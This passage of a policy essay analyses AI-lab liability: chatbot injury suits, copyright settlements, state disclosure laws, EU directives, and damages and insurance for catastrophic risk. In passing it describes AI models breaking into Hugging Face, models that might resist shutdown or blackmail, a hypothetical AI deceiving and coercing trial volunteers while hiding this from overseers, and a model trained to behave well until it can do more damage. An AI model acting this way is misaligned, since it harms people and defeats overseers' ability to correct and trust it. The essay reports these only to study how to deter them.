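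In theory the lab would take the larger attack into account anyway, because it would have to pay for that too if it happened. But the lab can't learn from a $5m judgment that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of the larger attack. Near-miss damages are meant to add the missing $50m to what the lab pays.

OpenAI became more cautious after the incident. In September Altman said he was slowing the company's development, and at the end of that month OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, as ABC News reports. At that point, no court had ordered it to pay anything over the hack. Fear of future lawsuits may have contributed, but the hack itself, the publicity and the political pressure are at least as plausible explanations.

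### Injury and copyright suits in late 2026

Most people who sue AI developers over injuries allege that a chatbot harmed its own user. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. More cases have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law filed in October. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, are suing on most of the available legal theories, including strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict.

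Several plaintiffs also complain that labs move too fast. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after allegedly taking ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs, accuse OpenAI of rushing out GPT-4o to keep up with Google and skipping necessary safety tests. This is probably the closest negligence law comes to examining the pace of development, and even here the jury would consider the skipped tests rather than the pace itself.

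The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoia. OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing in state court on behalf of the mother's estate. Seeborg found the two cases different enough for both to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but he didn't decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

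Settlements may keep appeals courts from deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of tort law, because most viable claims settle and the rest often take years. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from its consumer app 21 months later, in February 2026, so a jury that eventually rules on it will be judging a model that most people can no longer use. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that long lawsuits themselves have some deterrent effect, because companies want to avoid years of legal expense and bad publicity.

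The companies did change some of their practices after the suits. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about a year after the Garcia suit. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. These changes seem to be partly responses to liability, though regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is weaker evidence of liability's effect, since the company had newer models to replace it with and critics had long complained that it flattered its users. All of these measures made chatbots safer for their users, but none slowed the development of more capable models.

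In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, and in September its attorney general asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). A court that granted this would control the pace of development directly, which damages can't do. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could carry on. OpenAI has made a similar point, saying that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company", as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports. The request still seemed to be pending in late October.

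Texas followed in October with a suit under its deceptive trade practices act. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state has a practical advantage over private plaintiffs because it can seek a penalty for each deceptive act without proving exactly how ChatGPT injured each user. But a company can often cure a deception by changing its advertising, which wouldn't make the model any safer.

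Khan also counts on federal enforcers. Yet in the same article she complains that Trump's executive branch has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests and that judges are lenient toward corporate lawbreaking. If she is right, existing law is a weaker threat than her argument requires, and most of that threat comes from the states and private plaintiffs.

A copyright claim has cost a frontier lab far more than any known injury claim. Authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he refused to excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites and ordered a trial over them. Anthropic settled for $1.5bn, or about $3,000 per work before fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where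 US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The authors avoided most of the difficulties that injured people face. American copyright law sets damages per work, from $750 to $150,000 for wilful copying, so an owner doesn't have to prove how much she lost. At $3,000 each, the settlement covers about 500,000 works. The legal maximum for that many works would have been $75bn, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to risk a trial. A fixed sum for each violation and a clear record of who copied what can evidently make a lab pay without a new theory of AI liability.

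Legal exposure may also affect how labs design their models. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication, point to the public rulebook that OpenAI writes for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the rulebook treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, while its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. OpenAI may be strictest where it stands to lose the most money, but it is also much easier to write a firm rule about copying than one about medicine, where a refusal can also do harm.

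The Anthropic settlement penalised how the company obtained books, not how fast it trained models. A case against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York could go further, because the question is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use at all. The parties want Judge Sidney Stein to decide this without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). If the publishers win, labs may have to pay for copyrighted material whenever they train a model on it. That would make each new model more expensive, but the added cost would depend on the value of the books and articles, not on how dangerous the model is.

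### Shields, bills and the European directive

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the government shouldn't give labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that a week later he blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management and said labs can slow down whenever they want.

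Bessent seems to have confused two requests. The antitrust waiver Amodei requested would not affect an injured person's claim. But OpenAI did back an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, as FedScoop notes. Other proposals offer labs a safe harbour if they meet safety requirements.

The administration could also weaken liability without calling it an exemption. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace 50 different state ones. The order can't abolish state tort claims by itself, but Congress could by passing a national standard that overrides state law broadly enough. Bessent's promise therefore depends on whether such a statute expressly preserves people's right to sue under state law. The statute could also override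 California's ban on the autonomy defence.

The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. That classification would settle the argument between OpenAI and the families over whether ChatGPT is a product. The bill would also restrict the use of contracts to escape liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

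The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, property damage or the loss of personal data. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

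A company like Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in, though, because only individuals can claim under it. It also doesn't cover purely economic loss, or harm from a model that the developer is still testing and has not put on the market or into service. In many cases a developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that seems particularly well suited to frontier AI.

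A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered some of these gaps. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove under each country's negligence rules, which businesses can use as well as individuals. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position would still have to rely on national law.

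## What disclosure adds to liability

A claimant usually needs evidence that only the lab holds, and many victims never learn that they have a claim. Unless something forces labs to disclose this information, liability gives them much less reason to be careful than one would expect from reading the law.

### From an accident to a price

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a week of operations. Someone has to notice that AI was involved before the lab that made the agent bears any of the cost. The hospital's staff will see that an intruder got in, but an agent using a stolen password looks much like a person using one. If labs have to report serious misuse to a public authority, someone outside the lab can connect the lab's report to the break-in.

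The hospital then has to trace the attack to a particular model. The lab may have logs of everything the agent did, but American courts generally make a company hand over its records only after someone has filed a plausible lawsuit against it, and the hospital doesn't know whom to sue. Hugging Face avoided this problem in July only because OpenAI said its own models had broken in. Tracing can fail even when everyone knows which software was running. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how injured patients struggle to show whether the doctor or the AI system made the mistake.

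In a negligence case, the hospital must also show that the lab took too little care, which means comparing what the lab knew with what it did. Without internal documents, a court can look at what other labs do, but if they all skip a test, skipping it looks normal. Courts can reject that excuse. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although few tugboats carried one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. That comparison was possible because anyone could find out what a radio cost and what it did. Outsiders know far less about a safety test that a lab considered and dropped. An auditor might discover the omission, or an employee might report it.

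The last step is to price the risk. Courts do this through damages after the harm. Insurers and investors can do it beforehand through premiums and share prices, but only if they can tell careful labs from careless ones. Otherwise both pay the same for insurance and capital.

The chances of getting through these steps multiply. In the invented example of the month's delay, the lab waited under strict liability only if it had at least a 40% chance of having to pay. If victims notice AI's role in 80% of cases, trace half of those to the right lab, and win 75% of the resulting lawsuits, the lab pays in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of cases, so it releases the model today. If incident reports raised the share traced to the right lab from 50% to 70%, the lab would pay in 42% of cases and would wait, with no change to the rules on who is liable.

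### What labs have to report, and who gets to read it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

| What the lab must produce | Who sees it |
| --- | --- |
| A framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public |
| A report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments | The public, though the lab may redact trade secrets and security details |
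| Summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same office, which publishes anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

A claimant can therefore read what the lab promised to do, but not its reports of what went wrong, which the law exempts from public records requests. Once she sues the lab, she can ask the court to order it to produce its copies of those reports. The law also makes labs keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which helps if the case reaches court within that time.

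It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that only costs another company money may not qualify. Leaving such attacks out would be a serious omission if small incidents are the best warning of larger ones.

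New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar documents but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state lets an injured person sue over a missing report. California's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation, and New York's up to $3m for a repeat offence.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which let an auditor check whether a lab followed its own rules. California requires a lab only to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so anyone reading the lab's published framework has to take its word that it complied. How much an audit helps a claimant depends on whether she can read the findings. The White House Accord doesn't give her that access, since its signatories promise to send their audit reports to a committee of their own board.

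In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must red-team them, keep detailed technical documentation and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Kierans and colleagues note that the AI Office can demand full access to a developer's internal documentation, but that nobody outside the EU government can. The EU probably has the strongest inspection powers of the four jurisdictions, but a victim may learn less from them than from California's published reports.

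### Documents that show what a lab knew

Kierans and colleagues want labs to document the whole development process and not just the finished model. One of the authors is affiliated with Hugging Face, though they wrote the paper a year before the break-in. Under their scheme, a lab would:

- record the capabilities it intends to create, and its assessment of the risks, before training starts
- give auditors access to the inside of the model during development, as well as to its answers
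- stop and reassess when an unexpected capability appears
- share reports of surprising behaviour after release

The lab would also record each decision to accept a risk and the reasons for it. These records would be the most valuable ones in a negligence case. If managers decided to release a model two weeks early, a jury could read what harm they thought waiting would have prevented.

The paper then argues that many labs may already be breaching their duty of care. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and it suggests in its guidance on generative AI that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. Courts look at industry standards when they decide what is reasonable, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that a lab without such a plan would be liable for damage that results from not having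 one.

A voluntary standard can help to prove carelessness, but a court is unlikely to treat every departure from it as a breach. NIST tells companies to apply its framework as best suits their needs, so a lab can say that it did something else that was just as good. The claimant also has to prove causation. If a model helps someone to commit fraud, she would have to show that a lab with a plan for halting the model would have used it in time, which may be very hard when nobody foresaw the fraud.

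Kierans and colleagues also think good records would benefit the labs. They rely on research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough governance records could reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to get. That is plausible for a lab that found a problem and fixed it, because its records would prove that it took care. But records would also prove carelessness if a lab found a problem and released the model anyway.

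### Would investors refuse to fund a dangerous lab?

Teachout's claim that investors will keep companies from building a dangerous product relies on securities law. As she explains in The Capitol Forum, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can stop a company that hides a material risk from selling shares to the public. Anthropic's listing is the best test of her argument so far.

Anthropic disclosed the risk. In a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained before the public filing, the company warned that its models could create a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity" and might resist attempts to shut them down, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO*. It kept similar language in the version it filed publicly on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335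 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

Anthropic also told investors that people might sue over harm from its models and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that customers might bring claims over AI agents they had set up and supervised themselves, and that Anthropic considers the law on such agents unsettled.

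Even so, investors had ordered about six times the number of shares available by 12 November (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, 2026) and nearly seven times by the 16th (Dina, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*, 2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its expected range, and raised a record $81.3bn. They closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, while the main American indexes fell more than 2% (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

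Investors who learn of a risk normally offer less money rather than refuse to buy, and the reduction here would be small. The lab in the earlier example faced a 3% chance of a $50bn judgment, or $1.5bn in expected damages. That is 0.1% of the roughly $1.5tn at which the offer price valued Anthropic, or about 8 cents on an $83 share. Even a 3% chance that the shares become worthless should lower the price by only about $2.50. A shareholder also can't lose more than she paid, so harm beyond the value of the company doesn't affect what the shares are worth to her. Extinction doesn't affect her choice of investment at all. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would have the same value if AI killed everyone.

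The disclosures weren't much use for pricing the risk either. Thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, in a document that repeats a lot of standard legal language. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company describes harms only as possible costs to itself. He wants it to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. That might help victims more than investors, who still wouldn't know whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI unless both reported results from the same tests and the same kinds of incidents.

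The warnings also came too late to stop the product. Anthropic had raised $141bn by the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public, and still had about $131bn of it in cash and short-term investments. Teachout's mechanism would have to influence the private investors who paid for the early models, and they didn't need a public prospectus. If investors are eager to buy despite the warnings, the SEC can delay the offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

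Liability may still be able to influence investors. Many of them may have reasonably judged that courts seldom make AI labs pay for injuries. If a court had just ordered OpenAI to pay $100bn, Anthropic might have had to sell its shares for much less. The listing is evidence that disclosure adds little when the underlying liability is weak, which is the situation Teachout wants to change.

Public shareholders could make it harder for a lab to slow down. The Common Dreams piece cites at least $518bn in planned spending on computing over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic reportedly can't cancel, and predicts that investors will fight any pause. Their first reaction doesn't support that prediction, since the shares rose on the day of Amodei's second essay on pacing, but a six-week delay is short for a company with that much cash.

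### The reward for not knowing

Anthropic also warned investors of two problems that a rival avoids by saying less in public. Its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports, and its stance on safety could provoke a political backlash or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

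The same incentive can discourage a lab from testing at all. In another invented example, a lab has finished a model and could spend $1m on testing it for a particular danger. There is a 10% chance the danger exists. If it does, fixing it means a delay that costs $100m, while leaving it alone creates a 5% chance of a $4bn harm, or $200m in expected harm.

Testing the model, and fixing it if necessary, costs $1m + 0.1 × $100m = $11m on average. Not testing leaves 0.1 × $200m = $20m of expected harm. The lab ought to test. But suppose the victims' chance of winning a negligence case is 20% if the lab never looked and 90% if its own records show that it knew:

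| What the lab does | Its expected cost under negligence |
| --- | --- |
| Doesn't test | 0.1 × 20% × $200m = $4m |
| Tests, and fixes the danger if it finds one | $11m |
| Tests, and releases the model whatever it finds | $1m + 0.1 × 90% × $200m = $19m |

Not testing is the cheapest choice for the lab. If a fix cost only $20m, testing and fixing would cost $3m on average, and the lab would test. Negligence liability therefore discourages labs mainly from looking for dangers that are expensive to fix. At a frontier lab, these will often be the dangers that take a long delay to fix.

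Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance if victims always collect, because not testing would then cost the lab the full $20m. If victims collected only 30% of the time, not testing would cost $6m and the lab still wouldn't test. Japan's experience is also discouraging. Its law made nuclear operators strictly liable without any cap, yet research that Kierans and colleagues cite found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the years before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

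A more direct remedy is to require the test, as the EU does in general terms. The penalty for skipping it has to be large enough to deter the lab. In the example, the lab saves $7m by skipping the test, so a $1m fine of the kind California allows wouldn't be enough, even if the lab were certain to pay it. Regulators also can't require a test that nobody has invented, and a lab that doesn't want to find anything can run a required test badly.

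Courts could instead hold a missing record against the lab. American federal judges can already tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if a company failed to keep them and meant to deprive the other side of them. That rule doesn't cover a lab that never ran the test, because it has no record to lose. Florida's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1987, when a hospital hadn't kept an adequate report of an operation. It ruled that if the inadequate report prevents a patient from proving her case, the court should presume the hospital was negligent unless the hospital can show otherwise.

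A rule like that would work well in the example. If a missing test raised the victims' chance of winning from 20% to 90%, not testing would cost the lab $18m, so it would choose to test for $11m. But the presumption helps only victims who have identified the right lab. If they could do so in only half of all cases, not testing would cost at most $10m and would again be the cheapest choice. A rule about missing records therefore also requires incident reports.

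The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have created a rule of this kind for negligence. A company that defied an order to disclose evidence would have been presumed to have breached its duty of care, though it could have tried to rebut this. The rule would have covered only AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring or medicine, and probably not a general-purpose model that a lab was still testing. The revised Product Liability Directive has a similar presumption that a product was defective, but it allows a narrower set of claims.

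Protected reporting reduces the legal risk of disclosing problems. A 2005 American law lets hospitals send reports of medical errors to safety organisations, and generally stops plaintiffs from using those reports in court. Patients can still get the original medical records. An equivalent law for AI labs would shield reports of near misses, but not the underlying logs or test results, and labs would still have to compensate victims. If the shield also covered test results, a lab could report a danger, release the model anyway and withhold the best evidence from the people the model harmed.

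These rules don't help much if outsiders don't know what is missing, which is why Teachout wants stronger whistleblower laws. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who hears that a manager cancelled a test may have to rely on general employment law. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be a better source, since a lab can't easily avoid learning about a danger that someone else is looking for. They could also spot hidden capabilities that would undermine a pacing agreement. Whether a claimant could use their findings depends on the contracts the evaluators sign, and a lab has reason to insist on confidentiality.

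## Harms larger than a lab can pay

Suppose the lab in the example of the month's delay has only $10bn, rather than enough to pay for a $50bn disaster. A court could still award the victims $50bn, but the lab would lose its $10bn and go bankrupt, just as it would after a $10bn disaster. Waiting a month cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves the lab an expected $100m (1% of $10bn) but still costs it $200m. The lab therefore releases the model today, even under strict liability and even if it is certain to lose in court.

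### A judgment nobody can collect

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) added this possibility to the standard accident model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with assets *A* that could cause a larger harm *h* behaves as if the harm were only *A*. It minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, where *x* is its spending on care and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, while the cost to society is still *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one.

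The injurer takes too little care and also does too much of the activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant because it would never have to pay for the billions in damage an accident could cause. Our lab expects to pay 3% of $10bn, or $300m, if it releases today. It will therefore release any model that it values at more than $300m, even though the release exposes outsiders to $1.5bn of expected harm.

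Larger awards don't help, because a lab that can't pay $50bn won't be deterred by a multiplier that raises the bill to $167bn. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the lab, a worse one also costs it nothing more. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of a company whose AI might kill a million people and which has no further financial reason to prevent more deaths.

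Negligence works better than strict liability here if courts are willing to consider whether the lab should have delayed. If they decide that reasonable care includes waiting the month, our lab faces $300m in expected damages if it releases today and none if it waits, so it is better off spending $200m on the delay. Under strict liability, the lab would still be liable after waiting, and the delay would only make the ruinous judgment less likely. But if victims have just a 30% chance of winning a negligence case, the expected damages for releasing today fall to $90m, less than the cost of the delay, so negligence doesn't make the lab wait either.

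Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for catastrophic harms partly for this reason. He adds that a lab's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from ruin, which they couldn't say under strict liability. One of his examples shows how far this goes. A developer with $5bn could cause $200bn of harm, and it can choose between three levels of safety:

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster |
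| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10m | 1% |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% |

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two stronger safety levels, but the arithmetic supports this only for the advanced level. With basic safety, the developer expects to lose 1% of $5bn, or $50m. To escape liability, it would therefore spend another $40m on advanced safety but not the additional $190m that the other level requires. Yet spending that $190m would reduce expected harm by $1.8bn.

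In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that nobody could collect compensation after human extinction or the collapse of the legal system. Even a lab with $10tn would therefore expect to pay no damages for extinction. Its leaders have some reason for care because they would die too, but Weil says they wouldn't feel the loss of eight billion people in the same way. If a precaution reduces only the chance of extinction, ordinary damages give the lab no reason to take it.

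### How much real labs could pay

The largest developers have far more than $10bn. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20bn, which he considers the most liability insurance that one company could buy. He found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, while many startups plausibly couldn't. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

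Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash, or even $80bn. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the paper. His conclusion weakens a standard argument for insurance, though he supports compulsory insurance on other grounds.

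His figures are from mid-2025, and Anthropic, at least, has become much richer since then. Its June 2026 reserves and share sale proceeds total about $212bn. Trout objects that the simple model ignores future profits. Anthropic's owners could lose more than its cash, because bankruptcy could wipe out shares that were worth about $1.5tn at the offer price. They therefore have good reason to care about a $50bn judgment.

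When harms exceed what labs can pay, labs have less reason to care about the difference between a very large disaster and an even larger one. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives the costs of Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic as reference points. The table compares these costs with the insurance figures from Weil and Trout.

| Amount | What it measures |
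| --- | --- |
| $10bn to $20bn | The most liability insurance one company can probably buy |
| $125bn | Estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina |
| $1.1tn | The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers |
| $16tn | Estimated cost of the pandemic to the United States |

No lab could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Anthropic might survive a judgment as large as the damage from Hurricane Katrina, although it has already committed much of its money to computing.

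Competition also gives labs little reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout points out that customers avoid a model that makes things up, so labs have a commercial reason to fix such errors. But hardly any customer will switch labs because a competitor's model is slightly less likely to help start a pandemic. He therefore thinks insurance could do the most good for these catastrophes, even if the biggest labs can afford ordinary damages.

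Governments could instead order a lab to take a precaution, whatever its assets. Shavell notes that such rules don't make injurers pay for the risk that remains, so they may do too much of the risky activity. Near-miss damages, compulsory insurance and shared liability are meant to make labs pay for some of that risk.

### Damages for near misses

Weil would charge labs for catastrophic risks while the labs are still solvent. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 people, doing $100,000 of harm to each. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, which is $2bn of expected harm. Weil would split that $2bn among the victims as punitive damages, giving each $20m on top of the $100,000.

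The injury a lab is sued over has to be related to the catastrophe, because the lab will spend money on preventing whatever leads to the award. Stopping a system from deceiving volunteers may also stop it from deceiving people about something worse. If juries gave the same award to patients who overdosed because of a misprinted drug label, the lab would spend its money on proofreading, and the catastrophe would remain just as likely.

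Weil includes this in a formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With slightly simplified symbols, a victim's punitive award is:

*S* = *N* × (*c*/*C*) × (*e*/*E*)

- *N* is the expected harm that nobody could practically collect.
- *c* is this victim's ordinary compensation, and *C* is the total harm the system is expected to cause that courts can compensate.
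- *e* measures how closely the catastrophic risk follows this victim's injury, and *E* is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

If precautions that halve the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *e* is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. Suppose deception caused half the injuries in the drug trial, with *e* at 1, and misprinted labels caused the other half, with *e* at 0. The average *e* is 0.5, so each deceived victim gets $40m, the others get nothing extra, and the total is still $2bn.

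Charging exactly $2bn would be too little, though. If the chance of a near miss was only 20%, the lab expected to pay 20% of $2bn, or $400m, for creating a $2bn risk. The court has to divide the award by the chance of a near miss, just as it would multiply damages for a lab that often escapes liability. The formula does this if *C* is the harm expected before the release. However, Weil suggests that juries could use the harm the system actually caused, which would make the award too small.

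The lab with $10bn can't pay $40bn of the $50bn harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $1.2bn if it releases today and $0.8bn if it waits. We assume that waiting doesn't change the chance of a near miss, and ignore the small ordinary damages from one. The last column includes the $100m that waiting already saved the lab.

| How the court sets the award | Chance of a near miss | Award if released today | Award if it waited | What waiting saves the lab |
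| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected unpaid harm | 20% | $1.2bn | $0.8bn | $180m |
| Expected unpaid harm ÷ chance of a near miss | 20% | $6bn | $4bn | $500m |
| Expected unpaid harm ÷ chance of a near miss | 5% | $24bn | $16bn | $100m |

Because the delay costs $200m, the lab waits only in the middle row. In the last row either award would bankrupt it, so it gains nothing from the smaller award. Near-miss damages therefore work best when near misses are fairly common.

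Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warnings are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that at least some warnings will come. But someone also has to sue for damages, and Hugging Face isn't known to have done so.

A lab could also try to prevent the small injuries that serve as warnings without fixing their cause. Weil's formula partly discourages this. If the lab halves the small injuries and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, it still owes the same total, which the court divides among fewer victims. But if it eliminates the small injuries, it owes nothing. In the middle row of the table, that would save the lab $1.2bn in expected punitive damages, much more than it saves by waiting. It might do this by training a model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour, which at worst would produce a model that behaves well until it has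 an opportunity to do far more damage.

Juries would also have to estimate very small probabilities. American regulators value a life at roughly $10m, according to AXRP, so the deaths of eight billion people would come to $80,000tn, even without counting future generations. The expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then $80bn. If one expert says the chance was one in 100 million and another says one in 10,000, the jury has to choose between $800m and $8tn.

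Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Specialists could test whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely that would be. The jury would have to judge the risk from what the lab knew or should have known when it released the model, which is hard to do after seeing what went wrong.

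He also thinks large jury errors are acceptable as long as awards are roughly right on average. That is less convincing when the lab has limited assets, because the overestimates don't make up for the underestimates. If the right award is $6bn and a jury gives $60bn, our lab pays only $10bn. If another jury gives $0.6bn, the lab keeps the other $5.4bn.

The constitutional limits may be the hardest problem. The $2bn award in the drug trial is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court test that Calandrillo criticises caps the ratio at ten. Under that cap, the victims could collect at most $100m in punitive damages, 5% of what Weil's method requires. The invented Hugging Face judgment would just fit under the cap, with $50m in punitive damages on top of $5m in ordinary damages. Weil says some precedents support higher ratios. State courts or legislatures could drop the usual requirement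 of malice or recklessness, but they can't waive a constitutional limit.

### Making labs buy insurance

Compulsory insurance makes a lab pay before any harm or near miss occurs. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium.

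The law has to require liability insurance because an injurer who can't cover the harm has little reason to buy a policy. Most of the premium would pay for damages that the injurer could otherwise avoid by going bankrupt. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that such an injurer never buys liability insurance voluntarily if it cares only about its average financial result.

Suppose our lab has to insure the $40bn it can't pay. A fair premium is $1.2bn (3% of $40bn) if the lab releases today and $0.8bn if it waits. Waiting saves $400m on the premium and $100m on the lab's own expected losses, for a total of $500m. That equals the expected harm the delay prevents, so the lab waits.

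This works only if the insurer can see what the lab does and adjust the premium. If the premium is the same either way, waiting saves the lab only the original $100m, so it releases today. If such a policy covers the whole $50bn, the lab has none of its own money at risk and saves nothing by waiting. Shavell found that compulsory full insurance can make injurers take less care than they would with no insurance, if insurers can't observe their care.

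But even a fixed premium can discourage a lab from releasing models. A lab that has to pay $1.2bn before it can release a model won't release one that is worth only $500m. If it has to pay again for each new model, it may release fewer. Insurance could therefore slow development even if it did little to make each model safer.

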